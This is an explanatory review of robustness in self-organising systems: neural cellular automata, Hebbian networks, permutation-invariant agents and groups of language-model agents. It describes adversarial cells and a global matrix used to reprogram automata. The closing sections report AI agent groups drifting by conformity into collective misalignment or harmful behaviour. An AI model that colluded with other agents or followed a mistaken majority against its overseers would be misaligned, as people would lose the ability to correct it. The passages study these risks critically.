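### Larger wounds and close neighbours

Repair also depends on how much damage there is. In *Texture Regenerating and Grafting Using Genome-Driven Neural Cellular Automata*, Catrina, Plajer and Băicoianu (2026) trained single automata to produce up to eight different textures. Three extra channels in each cell hold a binary code, called the genome, that specifies which texture to produce. An automaton trained on one texture can repair it without any deliberate damage in training. An automaton trained on several tended to fill a hole with patches of the wrong textures, which the researchers corrected by training it on damage with a radius of 15 to 25 pixels.

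They then damaged patches of various sizes and used LPIPS to measure how much the repaired textures differed from the originals. LPIPS uses a trained neural network to estimate how different two images look, with lower values meaning greater similarity.

| Radius of damage (pixels) | Difference, whole image | Difference, local comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| 15–25 | 0.222 | 0.031 |
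| 25–35 | 0.241 | 0.072 |
| 35–45 | 0.278 | 0.068 |
| 45–55 | 0.330 | 0.070 |

The difference across the whole image is partly due to hole size, since a larger repair affects more of the picture. The local difference more than doubles once the damage exceeds the sizes used in training. Catrina and colleagues judge that repair generally works up to 35 pixels, though they also show a failure at that size. Beyond 45 pixels, repair becomes unreliable, and the texture sometimes settles into a degraded state.

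Their automata can also grow two textures side by side, but over long runs one may spread until it replaces the other. Larger grids reduce this drift. If damage destroys much of the boundary between the textures, the boundary may grow back in a different place because the cells have no coordinates to fix its position. Turing patterns have the same limitation.

A second organism nearby can also cause instability. In *Identity Increases Stability of Neural Cellular Automata*, Stovold (2025) grew pairs of geckos close together, using models trained only on geckos growing alone. With the original design, the geckos' boundaries often broke down and tumour-like growths appeared. Stovold added a seventeenth channel, the identity channel, and compared three models. The control had the channel but no target value for it, the second learned to keep it at 1 in every living cell, and the third learned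 to copy whatever value the first cell had. He grew 560 pairs from each model for 1,000 steps.

Both models with a trained identity value were more stable than the control. The improvements were small to medium, and at the closest spacing, 6 cells, the second model did not differ significantly from the control. Every organism from the second model has the same value, so the channel cannot help cells distinguish their own organism from its neighbour, and the name "identity" may be misleading. The second model's benefit must have another cause, perhaps the extra constraint that training placed on the cells.

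Some of the geckos also moved out of each other's way, although training had not included movement or neighbours. This happened more often with the third model. Stovold's error measure penalised this movement because it compared each pair with an image of two geckos in their original places. He argues that a gecko that keeps its shape while moving is as stable as one that stays still. The third model was also less stable if its first cell had the value 0, possibly because training had given it too many attractors too close together.

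### Cells that classify their own shape

*Self-classifying MNIST Digits* (Randazzo, Mordvintsev and colleagues, 2020) gives cells a task whose correct answer can change, whereas a growing lizard always has the same target. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Every pixel that belongs to the digit becomes a living cell, and all the cells exchange signals with their neighbours to determine which digit they form. Each cell has ten output channels, one per digit, and the channel with the highest value is its answer.

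During training, the program replaced the digit partway through a run, and cells that belonged to both digits kept their old states. These cells therefore had to learn to change their answers. For example, when a 1 turns into a 7 with the same lower stroke, nothing changes in the immediate surroundings of the cells in that stroke, so information about the new digit can reach them only through signals that travel down from the top.

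The first version classified about 95 per cent of cells correctly, but agreement between cells was unstable. The share of digits in which every cell gave the same answer peaked at 78 per cent after 80 steps and fell to 66 per cent by step 200. The researchers traced this to the error measure used in training, which kept rewarding higher output values. The cells' internal values grew without limit, and the cells continued to disturb one another after they had agreed. A different measure, with a target of 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others, removed most of the decline. Adding noise to the updates during training improved agreement further.

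| Training | Correct cells at step 200 | Full agreement at its peak | Full agreement at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original error measure | 95.3% | 77.9% | 66.2% |
| New error measure | 94.7% | 85.5% | 85.2% |
| New error measure and noise | 95.3% | 88.2% | 88.1% |

The share of correct cells was almost the same in all three versions, so that figure alone would not have shown the instability. Even the best version failed on some unusual handwritten 1s and 9s, often switching back and forth between two answers. It also oscillated when given a shape that combined a 6 and a 9, and it mistook the 6 for a 4. Separate pieces of a digit cannot exchange signals.

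### Adversarial cells

Cells trained to mislead their neighbours are a harder test than randomly erased patches. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata*, Randazzo, Mordvintsev and colleagues (2021) attacked both the digit classifier and the lizard this way. They left the original network unchanged and trained a second network of the same design, which controlled only a small share of the cells. These adversarial cells could influence the others only through the signals that cells normally exchange.

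For the digits, the attack was meant to make every cell output "8", whatever the actual digit. The researchers trained it with adversaries making up 10 per cent of the cells. Training took about 2,000 steps, roughly a hundredth of what the original classifier had needed. The attack then often worked with adversaries making up only 1 per cent of the cells, which is at most about eight cells in a 784-pixel MNIST image. The article shows examples but does not give the success rate.

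When the researchers removed the adversaries after 200 steps, most digits returned to the correct answer. The adversaries evidently had to keep sending misleading signals to maintain the error. The classifier's ability to recover is little help while an attack continues. Gács's theorem does not cover this situation, because the adversarial cells permanently follow a different rule.

The lizard was much harder to change. One attack aimed to make its tail disappear, and each cell outside the tail had a 10 per cent chance of being an adversary. Depending on where the adversaries were, the tail vanished, the tail only shrank, or the whole pattern became unstable. Training this attack also took many more steps than training the attack on the digits.

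A second attack was meant to turn the lizard red. With 10 per cent adversaries, it failed and left the original cells unaffected. The original lizard has no red parts, so the researchers tested whether its cells could turn red at all by increasing the share of adversaries until the attack worked, at 60 per cent. Some of the original cells then turned red, but the pattern became very unstable when it ran for longer than in training. It was also unstable with 20 to 30 per cent adversaries.

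Randazzo and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because the digit may change at any time, so the classifier's cells must always be ready to revise their classifications in response to distant signals. They call these cells more "trusting". A lizard cell never has to become part of anything else, so it can ignore such signals. On this view, the readiness that lets the classifier adapt to a new digit also lets an attacker mislead it.

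The experiments fit this hypothesis but do not rule out other explanations. The digit attack required an answer that the cells already gave whenever they formed an 8, while the red lizard required a colour that its cells had never learned to produce. The two systems also differed in their filters and training. Where an attack failed, a better training procedure might still find one that succeeds. A clearer test would compare two otherwise identical automata, only one of which had learned to change its target.

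Randazzo and colleagues suspect that growing automata trained on many different pictures would be easier to attack. The texture experiments provide some indirect support, since automata with several textures tended to fill holes with the wrong one, whereas an automaton with one texture could repair itself without special training. If they are right, this is a problem for the fourth premise, because a useful AI system has to respond to new information and produce more than one result.

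### Changing every cell at once

The lizard resisted adversarial cells, but not a disturbance that affected all its cells in the same way. In another experiment, Randazzo and colleagues multiplied the 16 channels of every living cell by the same 16×16 matrix at every step. The matrix was symmetric, so it had only 136 independent values. They used gradient descent to find values that would change the lizard in a chosen way, without changing the original rule.

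This method produced lizards without a tail or without legs. It also produced a red lizard, which a 10 per cent share of adversarial cells had failed to produce. Removing the head worked least well because other details, such as the white markings on the back, also disappeared. The researchers could gradually weaken the effect on the tail by moving the matrix towards one that changes nothing. Moving it slightly past that point made the tail longer than normal, and moving it further eventually led to unlimited growth.

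The matrix acts on every cell, as an external field does on the Ising magnet, so no unaffected majority remains to correct the change. The lizard recovered its normal form when the researchers stopped applying the matrix, and they found no disturbance of this kind whose effect outlasted it.

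## Networks that grow themselves and designs with several levels

Once training ends, the neural network inside each cell of a neural cellular automaton stays the same, and only the states of the cells change. In other designs, the controller organises itself while it runs, by changing the strength of its connections, growing from a few units, or learning what its sensors measure. Some researchers also stack one level above another, as in animals, so that the upper level sets targets and the lower level finds ways to reach them. All these designs test the third premise, that designers can build such organisation into artificial systems or train systems to acquire it.

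### Weights that change during use

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that the connection between two nerve cells grows stronger when they are active together. Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, used a general form of this idea to control simulated robots. Every connection starts with a random weight w, which changes at each time step by

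Δw = η(Axy + Bx + Cy + D),

where x is the activity of the unit that sends the signal and y is the activity of the unit that receives it. The rule is local because it uses only the activity at the two ends of the connection. Suppose that η = 0.1, A = 1, B = C = 0 and D = −0.2. Activities of 0.8 and 0.5 then raise the weight by 0.02, while activities of 0.8 and −0.5 lower it by 0.06.

Each connection has its own five coefficients. An evolutionary program searches for them by trying many slightly different sets and moving towards those that score well. The network never receives the score while it runs, so it has to adjust its weights using only its sensory input.

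The main test used a four-legged robot. Fitness was the average distance covered by two bodies, one intact and one with a damaged right front leg. Najarro and Risi then damaged the left front leg instead. For comparison, they evolved the weights of an ordinary network of the same shape and kept them fixed during use.

| Body | Included in evolution? | Distance, Hebbian network | Distance, fixed weights |
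|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Yes | 1,051 | 1,604 |
| Right front leg damaged | Yes | 1,019 | 1,431 |
| Left front leg damaged | No | 452 | 68 |

The Hebbian network coped far better with the new injury, but the fixed network walked 40 to 53 per cent further on the familiar bodies. These figures come from the best solutions of a single evolutionary run. No fixed network managed the new injury in any run, while the Hebbian networks' results varied widely.

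The Hebbian network also corrected itself when the researchers set a third of its weights to zero. The weights recovered within about ten time steps, and the robot kept walking after a brief drop in performance. Starting from random values, the weights needed 30 to 80 steps to reach a working state. This fits the hypothesis that the evolved rules create an attractor among the possible sets of weights.

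However, this comparison does not separate the benefit of self-organising weights from the benefit of having any memory. The Hebbian network's changing weights serve as a memory, while the fixed network has none and so cannot accumulate information over time about which leg is damaged. A recurrent network, which feeds some of its activity back into itself, has a memory even when its weights are fixed. Najarro and Risi mention earlier work in which such a network learned new tasks with fixed weights, but they did not include one in their test.

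Giving every connection its own rule also requires many coefficients, 61,440 for a robot with 12,288 connections. In a 2021 follow-up, *Evolving and Merging Hebbian Learning Rules*, Pedersen and Risi let many connections share a rule and reported that fewer rules led to better generalisation.

### Growing a network from a seed

The Hebbian robot's weights organise themselves, but a person decided how many units it has and how they connect. *Towards Self-Assembling Artificial Neural Networks through Neural Developmental Programs* (Najarro, Sudhakaran and Risi, 2023) uses a second network, the developmental program, to determine these as well. Growth starts from a small seed, and each unit carries a short list of numbers. Neighbouring units exchange these numbers, and the program uses the result to determine whether a unit produces another. It also sets the strength of each connection from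 the numbers of the two units it connects. All units follow the same program, much as the cells of an embryo share a genome.

Najarro and colleagues call this work "initial steps". They tried the approach on several standard tasks and with four ways of training, including evolution and learning from labelled examples. They were investigating what growth contributes to learning. A network that can grow cannot necessarily regrow after damage. The lizard automata of Mordvintsev and colleagues, for example, could grow before they were trained to persist or to repair damage. In 2024 Plantec and colleagues extended the approach to networks that keep changing their structure during use, which is closer to what robustness requires.

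### Sensors in any order

A conventional network needs each input in a fixed place. If someone swaps two wires, the network may process the angle of a knee as the speed of a hip. In *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, Tang and Ha (2021) built an agent that still works after such swaps. Each of its sensory units receives the agent's previous action and only one sensory input, which is a single number for a walking robot or a patch of six by six pixels for a video game. All the units are copies of one small network and none has a fixed role, so each must infer what it is sensing from the inputs it receives.

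Every unit i sends out two messages, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. An attention mechanism, which weights messages by their relevance, combines them. In the simplest case, with a fixed query q and a weighting function σ, the result is

m = σ(qk₁)v₁ + σ(qk₂)v₂ + … + σ(qkₙ)vₙ.

A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so shuffling the inputs leaves m unchanged. This property, called permutation invariance, holds even if training always used the same order. An ordinary network could learn from examples to tolerate shuffling, but the walking robot's 28 inputs have about 3 × 10²⁹ possible orders, so training could cover only a tiny share of them.

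On the walking task, a conventional network scored 2,700 with its inputs in the usual order and 232 when they were shuffled. Tang and Ha's agent scored 2,576 with shuffled inputs. On a task that required swinging up and balancing a pole, their agent scored 472 under normal conditions, compared with 593 for the conventional network. Adding five inputs of pure noise lowered the agent's score only to 461. A conventional network trained with ten inputs fell to 137 when noise replaced five of them.

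Shuffling the sensor inputs during a run is harder for the agent. The units that control the robot have memory, so after a shuffle each one holds the history of a different sensor from the one it now receives. The agent then needs time to identify its inputs again.

| Time between shuffles | Pole balancing | Walking robot | Pong | Car racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 107 | 2,053 | −20 | 732 |
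| 100 steps | 242 | 2,406 | −10 | 768 |
| 500 steps | 407 | 2,548 | 18 | 805 |
| No shuffling during the run | 472 | 2,576 | 21 | 801 |

Scores in Pong range from −21 to 21, so frequent shuffling turned a perfect player into one that lost nearly every point. The same disturbance hardly affected the racing agent. The mathematical guarantee therefore covers the order of the inputs but not how quickly the agent recovers when that order changes.

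The agent is also only partly self-organising. Its sensory units have no controller, but one central network receives their combined message and chooses the action. The agent tolerates shuffled inputs because it sums the units' signals, and a sum is the same in any order. Designers can build this symmetry into a network whether or not it organises itself. The outputs lack this symmetry, so the agent would not cope if the connections to its motors were swapped. *Optimizing Sensory Neurons* (2025) continues this work with a different form of attention intended to speed up training.

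### Targets from a higher level

Multi-scale designs build on Levin's thesis that every level of an organism solves its own problems. Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization*, describe how the levels could work together. A higher level changes the landscape in which its parts move, and the parts follow the local slope, just as a marble rolls when its bowl is moved. In Gács's hierarchy, by contrast, the higher levels mainly correct damage that the lower ones cannot repair. Proposals for "organic alignment" extend the idea of nested levels to groups of AI agents.

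A simple artificial version is the moving salamander in *Goal-Guided Neural Cellular Automata* (Sudhakaran, Najarro and Risi, 2022). An encoder turns one of five goals (up, down, left, right or stay) into a list of numbers, which the program adds to the hidden channels of every living cell at every step. Together, the cells have to move the picture while keeping its shape. They did so for thousands of steps, along paths and on a larger grid not used in training.

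During training, every cell updated at every step. When each cell had only a 75 per cent chance of updating, the salamander still moved and roughly kept its shape. At 25 to 50 per cent, it lost its shape and moved only slightly. Sudhakaran and colleagues did not compare their system with a conventional controller. They note that it resembles the experiment in which Randazzo and colleagues applied one matrix to every cell of the lizard. A channel that lets a higher level steer all the cells could also let an attacker steer them.

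A hierarchical neural cellular automaton adds a second automaton on a coarser grid. Each cell in this upper grid receives a summary of a block of cells below and sends signals back to that block. Pande and Grattarola built such a system in 2023, and Bielawski and colleagues evolved such systems in 2024. The upper grid can carry information further in each step. If each upper cell covers a block of four by four, a signal needs about 16 steps instead of 64 to cross a grid 64 cells wide. But one faulty upper cell can then send wrong signals to 16 lower cells at once.

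### How much should the cells decide?

In *Evolutionary Implications of Self-Assembling Cybernetic Materials with Collective Problem-Solving Intelligence at Multiple Scales*, Hartl, Risi and Levin (2024) measured what competent parts contribute. They evolved 8-by-8 grids of cells to form a Czech flag within 25 steps. One part of the genome specified each cell's starting state, and another specified a small neural network that all the cells shared. At every step, the network proposed a change to each cell's state, and the program added random noise.

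The researchers varied the cells' competency by adjusting the probability that a cell carried out its proposed change. At 0 per cent, the genome had to encode the flag directly in the starting states, and nothing corrected the noise. At 100 per cent, every cell acted at every step. They counted how many generations evolution took to produce a correct flag.

| Noise level | Competency with the fastest evolution | Evolution with no competency |
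|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% or close to it | Fastest |
| 0.125 | 25% | Slower |
| 0.25 | 50% | Slower |
| 0.375 and 0.5 | 50% | No solution within 2,000 generations |

Evolution was never fastest at full competency. Hartl, Risi and Levin suspect that early in evolution, when the cells' rules are still random, cells that act at every step destroy good starting patterns. In another experiment, evolution could also change the competency level. In most lineages, it fell to zero without noise and rose to the maximum with strong noise.

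The failure without competency is unsurprising. The drift caused by independent noise grows with the square root of the number of steps, so at a noise level of 0.5 a cell's values drift by about 0.5 × √25 = 2.5 over the 25 steps. Because the program limits these values to between −3 and 3, drift of this size can disrupt any starting pattern. A more demanding baseline would be cells that restore their own values without communicating. The experiment shows that a system needs some form of correction when there is noise, but not that the correction has to be collective.

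Some automata that had evolved at noise levels of 0.25 or 0.5 also performed well at much higher levels, and for 100 steps instead of 25. One automaton that had evolved full competency without noise still kept the flag intact for at least 25 steps at a noise level of about 0.25. In longer runs, it sometimes kept the flag and sometimes lost it quickly. Automata that could already produce the Czech flag needed as few as 20 further generations to evolve some other two-colour flags, while evolving the Czech flag from scratch took well over 100.

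The experiment is "multi-scale" only in a limited sense. Fitness was scored on the whole flag, but no higher level set targets for the cells while the flag was forming. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the value of competent parts than for the value of several levels of control.

### Long-range connections

The cells in *BraiNCA*, by Pio-Lopez, Hartl and Levin (2026), can exchange signals with distant cells as well as neighbours and use attention to weight what they receive. Information no longer has to travel cell by cell, but the system is less strictly local. When 256 cells were trained to form a smiley face, long-range links reduced the average training time from 658 to 454 episodes. Letting each cell see a five-by-five block instead of a three-by-three one, without long-range links, reduced it more, to 384 episodes.

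The second task was to land a simulated spacecraft in wind and turbulence. Each of four regions of the grid voted for one action, such as firing the main engine. The researchers also tried arranging the regions in a T shape that matched the positions of the lander's engines.

| Layout | Successful training runs, no long-range links | Successful training runs, with long-range links |
|---|---|---|
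| Square | 84.3% | 77.4% |
| T shape | 88.4% | 85.4% |

Long-range links made success less likely in both layouts, and the best result came from the T shape without them. Pio-Lopez and colleagues suspect that their pattern of links was too simple. They call designs more robust when training succeeds more often, which doesn't show whether the trained controller survives damage. They describe their approach as "damage-tolerant" but report no test in which they damaged the cells or cut the links. They also don't compare it with an ordinary neural network. The company that sponsors research in Levin's laboratory also supported this work.

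### Lists that sort themselves

*Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (Zhang, Goldstein and Levin, 2024) looks for similar competencies in a much simpler system. An ordinary sorting program has a central procedure that compares the numbers in a list and moves them. In the paper's version, each number follows its own rule. Under one of the rules, a number swaps places with any neighbour that is on the wrong side of it. Some numbers are faulty and never start a swap, and in a harsher variant they cannot move at all. The paper reports that lists with faulty numbers sorted themselves more reliably than traditional programs could sort them.

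For example, suppose that in the list 3, 1, 2, the 3 never starts a swap but other numbers can still move it. The 1 swaps with the larger number on its left, giving 1, 3, 2. The 2 then does the same, which sorts the list. Either member of a misplaced pair can start the swap, so a single faulty element does not prevent it. If the 3 cannot move at all, however, neither of the other numbers can get past it, and the list stays unsorted.

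Zhang and colleagues also observed that lists sometimes became less ordered for a while as the sorting worked around a faulty element. When the elements followed two different algorithms, those with the same algorithm tended to cluster during sorting, although no rule required it. The researchers interpret such behaviour as a basic form of problem-solving that nobody explicitly programmed.

This interpretation is contentious because there are simpler explanations. Lake and Ro's rule R also increases the number of errors before removing them, as a direct result of its two alternating operations. Elements with the same algorithm move in similar ways, which could be enough to bring them together. The advantage over traditional programs also depends on the choice of baseline. Traditional sorting programs assume that every move succeeds, but a central program could check each move and, if it failed,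 have the other element start the exchange, which would give it the same redundancy. Whichever interpretation is correct, the experiment shows that local rules can tolerate some faulty parts.

### Size, computing cost and varied training

All of these systems are small compared with large language models, which have billions of parameters. The flag's cells share a network with fewer than 200 parameters, the salamander's automaton has about 10,000, and Najarro and Risi's largest controller, which drives a simulated racing car, has 92,690 weights. The third premise therefore holds for small systems on narrow tasks, but the experiments do not show whether the same methods would work at the scale of current AI.

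None of the comparisons shows an advantage when the amount of computation is equal. Najarro and Risi used the same evolutionary method for both of their networks, but the Hebbian one had five times as many values to evolve and updated its weights at every step. Hartl, Risi and Levin kept the number of evolved values equal, but they measured speed in generations, and a generation takes more computation if 64 cells each run a neural network 25 times. Tang and Ha trained their racing agent for about ten days on 256 processors, and they warn that attention becomes computationally demanding when an image is divided into many small patches.

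Varied training is the main alternative to self-organisation. In 2019 researchers at OpenAI trained a conventional recurrent network to manipulate a Rubik's cube with a robot hand, using simulations whose physical properties varied at random. The real hand kept working when they put a rubber glove on it or tied some of its fingers together, although the training had included neither. Najarro and Risi expect their Hebbian robots to need training on many bodies with random damage to generalise reliably, so the two approaches may work best together.

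Tang and Ha's racing experiment includes a more direct comparison. They trained agents on a road surrounded by grass and then replaced the grass with four unfamiliar images. One competing method was AttentionAgent, which drives by selecting a few important patches of the image. Another combined AttentionAgent with NetRand, which randomly alters the appearance of the images during training.

| Background | AttentionAgent | AttentionAgent with varied training | Tang and Ha's agent |
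|---|---|---|---|
| Grass, as in training | 901 | 885 | 801 |
| "KOF" | −81 | −51 | 646 |
| "Mt. Fuji" | −57 | 709 | 503 |
| "Ukiyoe" | −107 | 656 | 661 |
| "DS" | −56 | 122 | 171 |

Varied training greatly improved the conventional agent's performance on two of the four new backgrounds and helped a little on a third, but failed on the fourth. The agent averaged 359 points across the four, compared with 495 for Tang and Ha's agent, which had trained on grass alone. On this task, varied training provided much, but not all, of the same robustness. This form of varied training could not have helped with shuffled image patches, because it changed the appearance of the images and not the order of their patches.

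Pezzulo and Levin argue that organisms constantly face changes that nobody could have fully specified in advance. On this view, varied training will always leave gaps, because designers can only vary what they think of. The flag that evolved without noise but still withstood it partly supports their argument. But its cells had evolved to turn a wrong starting pattern into the right one, so correcting errors was already part of their task. Similarly, the Hebbian robot's new injury was a mirror image of one it had already experienced. To test the argument properly, researchers would have to give a conventional network with memory the same amount of computation and varied training as a self-organising system, then expose both to disturbances that neither system's designers had anticipated.

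## Groups of AI agents that organise themselves

The systems described so far consist of tiny networks that can do little alone. Some researchers instead build groups of AI agents. Each agent runs on a complete language model and can read instructions, write messages and use tools. The agents can divide work and check one another's answers, so a group might stay reliable when a member fails. But they can also copy one another's mistakes, or cooperate on something that nobody wanted.

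### Organic alignment

Softmax, a San Francisco start-up founded by Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin, hopes to make AI safe through self-organisation. Its mission statement, *Align to flourish*, describes what the company calls organic alignment, in which individuals that depend on one another come to share the goal of the whole group's flourishing. The statement's main example is the body, where liver cells and muscle cells do very different things but both serve the organism.

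Softmax plans to start with simple game-like worlds in which agents learn by trial and error to align with each other in small groups. Successful groups would then act as larger agents, which would learn to form groups of their own. After enough rounds, the agents should be able to align with humans in the same way. The plan resembles Levin's multi-scale competency, and the company has listed Levin among its collaborators.

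Softmax calls the alternative hierarchical alignment, which means making an AI system follow a person's intentions or a set of rules. Softmax argues that this works until the person or the rules are wrong, which becomes more likely as the system gets smarter. Control would therefore work best on weak systems, where people need it least. Organic alignment should improve as agents become more capable, because they learn to align themselves.

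The mission statement sets out a research programme and reports no experimental results. It claims that an aligned group becomes a new individual, more than the sum of its parts. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) proposes a way to test such claims with information theory. If two agents' choices together predict what the group does next, but neither agent's choices do so alone, the group has some structure that can't be found by studying each member separately. The method also distinguishes coordination that improves performance from agents that happen to change in step.

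One objection to the comparison with the body is that bodies get cancer, so even the standard example of organic alignment sometimes fails. Softmax could reply that it describes alignment as constant learning, not as a state that a group reaches once and keeps. Another objection is that a body relies on more than shared goals. It also destroys many of the immune cells that would attack its own tissues, which looks more like control.

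Cells also have a reason to cooperate that AI agents may lack. Nearly all the cells in a body descend from one egg and carry the same genes, and most can pass those genes on only by helping the body to reproduce. Agents from competing companies have no comparable stake in one another's success. Softmax bases alignment on mutual dependence, not kinship, and points out that people form teams and nations. This reply is reasonable while the dependence lasts, but an AI system that becomes far more capable than people may stop needing them. Softmax argues that control fails when AI becomes strong, and the same criticism may therefore apply to organic alignment.

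A group can also align perfectly on a goal that harms outsiders, as a criminal gang or a price-fixing cartel does. Softmax plans to address this by bringing humans into the group, but only as the last step, so the agents first learn to align with one another while humans are outsiders.

### A million steps without an error

Researchers at the company Cognizant and the University of Texas have used a group of agents for a more limited purpose, to correct random errors (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). They chose the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks has 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks require 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments in 2025,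 language models working alone usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

The researchers' system, MAKER, gives each agent a single move to make:

1. The agent receives the current position, the previous move and a strategy for the whole puzzle. It answers with the next move and the position that results.
2. A program discards the answer if its format is wrong or if it is longer than 750 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process.
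3. The program collects more answers to the same step until one of them is k votes ahead of every other.
4. The winning position goes to the next agent.

All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini. If each answer is correct with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the correct one wins the vote with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of solving the whole puzzle without a mistake.

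| Required lead (k) | 1 answer in 1,000 wrong | 1 in 100 wrong | 1 in 10 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% | 0% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 99% | 0% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 98% |

GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was low enough to require a lead of only three votes, and the system solved the puzzle with no errors. The great majority of steps needed just three votes, but one took 18 rounds.

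A lead of three votes requires at least three answers per step, or more than three million in total. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the cost rises slightly faster than the length of the task. Giving each agent more moves to make would be much more expensive. If 1 per cent of moves are wrong, an agent that has to make 1,000 moves gets them all right about four times in 100,000. Votes for the correct sequence would then be so rare that, according to the researchers' formula, the task would cost about 23,000 times as much. Meyerson and colleagues also estimate that using a small model saved them thousands of dollars compared with other commercial models.

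The puzzle suits this method unusually well because every step has one correct answer under the given strategy. An ordinary computer program could solve the whole puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they tested models' ability to carry out a plan, not to devise one. In preliminary experiments with multiplication, they also had agents divide up the task themselves.

MAKER is good evidence for error correction but not for self-organisation, because people divided the task into steps and a central program counts the votes and passes on the results. The agents never see one another's votes, which helps to keep their errors independent.

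### Models that make the same mistakes

The calculation assumes, as von Neumann's did, that errors are independent, but in MAKER they were not entirely so. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones. The researchers expected the first two votes to both be wrong on one or two steps at most, but found far more such steps when they accepted long answers and repaired faulty formatting. Discarding these answers removed many of the shared errors, which suggests that when a model's answer is overlong or badly formatted, its reasoning has often gone wrong too.

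Discarding responses does not help if a model confidently gives the same wrong answer. Suppose that on just one of the million steps the model gives the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the correct answer wins that step only 23 per cent of the time, so the whole task succeeds at most that often. Requiring a lead of eight lowers this to 4 per cent, because extra votes make the model's most frequent answer more likely to win.

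Using several different models might help, but different models also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined answers from 349 models in one data set and 71 in another. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, chose the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. The errors of more accurate models were more alike. Replacing weak models with more accurate ones therefore reduces the number of mistakes, but makes a vote less likely to catch those that remain.

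*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice problems. All 37 failed on 160 of them. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options for each problem, the most popular one would have received about 23 per cent of the choices. On seven problems, at least 36 models chose the same wrong option. However, such agreement sometimes showed that the test was flawed, so studies that trust the official answers may overstate how often models share mistakes.

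The effect of shared mistakes on voting also depends on how often they occur. Two models may always agree when both are wrong but hardly ever be wrong together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore uses a measure that accounts for both how often the models are wrong together and how often they then agree. It samples several answers to a question from each model and pairs every answer from one with every answer from the other, so five answers from each give 25 pairs. If both answers are correct in ten pairs, at least one is wrong in the other 15. If both give the same wrong answer in six of those 15, the score is 6/15, or 0.4. A score near zero means that comparing the two models' answers would expose nearly every error.

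### Agreement by majority

Agents that can see one another's choices may come to agree without being told to. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied this in groups of up to 1,000 agents in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (2026; earlier version released in 2024 as *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*). Each agent starts with one of two meaningless options, assigned at random. The program then repeatedly picks one agent, shows it what all the others have chosen and asks it to choose again.

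Most models tended to adopt the more popular option. Let m be the share of agents that favour the first option minus the share that favour the second. The probability that an agent chooses the first option was close to

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)],

where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. At β = 0, the agents choose at random, and the larger β is, the more closely they follow the majority. The formula fitted nine of ten models. The exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, sometimes went against small majorities.

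The same formula describes a magnet in which every spin interacts equally with all the others. This mean-field assumption fails for the Ising grid but holds here because each agent sees the whole group. The group settles where m = tanh(βm). If β is 1 or less, the only solution is m = 0, so no lasting majority forms. At β = 1.5, m is about 0.86, so 93 per cent of the agents share an opinion at any one time. Complete agreement within a reasonable time requires β to exceed roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

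For most models, β fell as the group grew, so each had a maximum group size for reliable agreement. It was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest group in the study. In another experiment, the researchers started with 150 agents running on Llama 3 70B and kept splitting any group that failed to agree until every group could. These models are now old, but the study found that more capable models could generally agree in larger groups.

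Researchers disagree about why β falls. De Marzo and colleagues attribute it to the social situation described in the prompt, because list length had little effect on how well the models did on simple counting tasks. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) concluded instead that the models have trouble recognising weak majorities in long lists, though they recognised a three-to-one majority perfectly in groups of any size. If this is correct, a very large group might never reach agreement from a random start but could maintain an existing agreement.

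The agents in the study react to the whole group and not just to their neighbours, so they do not meet the strict definition of self-organisation, although the study is often described as showing it. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) compared groups that could communicate globally, only with neighbours or not at all. The agents had different incentives but had to agree on a colour, red or blue. Most of the groups running on open models, which anyone can download, failed to reach consensus without global communication. With most models, groups that communicated only locally produced blocks of agreement no larger than random choices would have, and sometimes smaller. More capable parts evidently do not guarantee that order will form locally, even though simple majority rules can maintain order among far less capable cells.

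### A stable mistake

Following the majority makes a group's opinion robust. If everyone in a group with β = 3 has chosen the first option and somebody resets one agent to the second, that agent returns to the majority at its next choice with 99.8 per cent probability. The consensus is an attractor, so the group corrects deviations from it whether the majority is right or wrong.

The agreement experiment had no right answer, so it could not test whether agents would resist a mistaken majority. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) also points out that the agents had no memory of earlier rounds and that their choices had no consequences. The follow-up study, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), argues that conformity can lead a group into harmful behaviour even if each agent would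 behave well alone. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) likewise found that groups can develop biases along with shared conventions. Testing agents one at a time would not reveal these problems.

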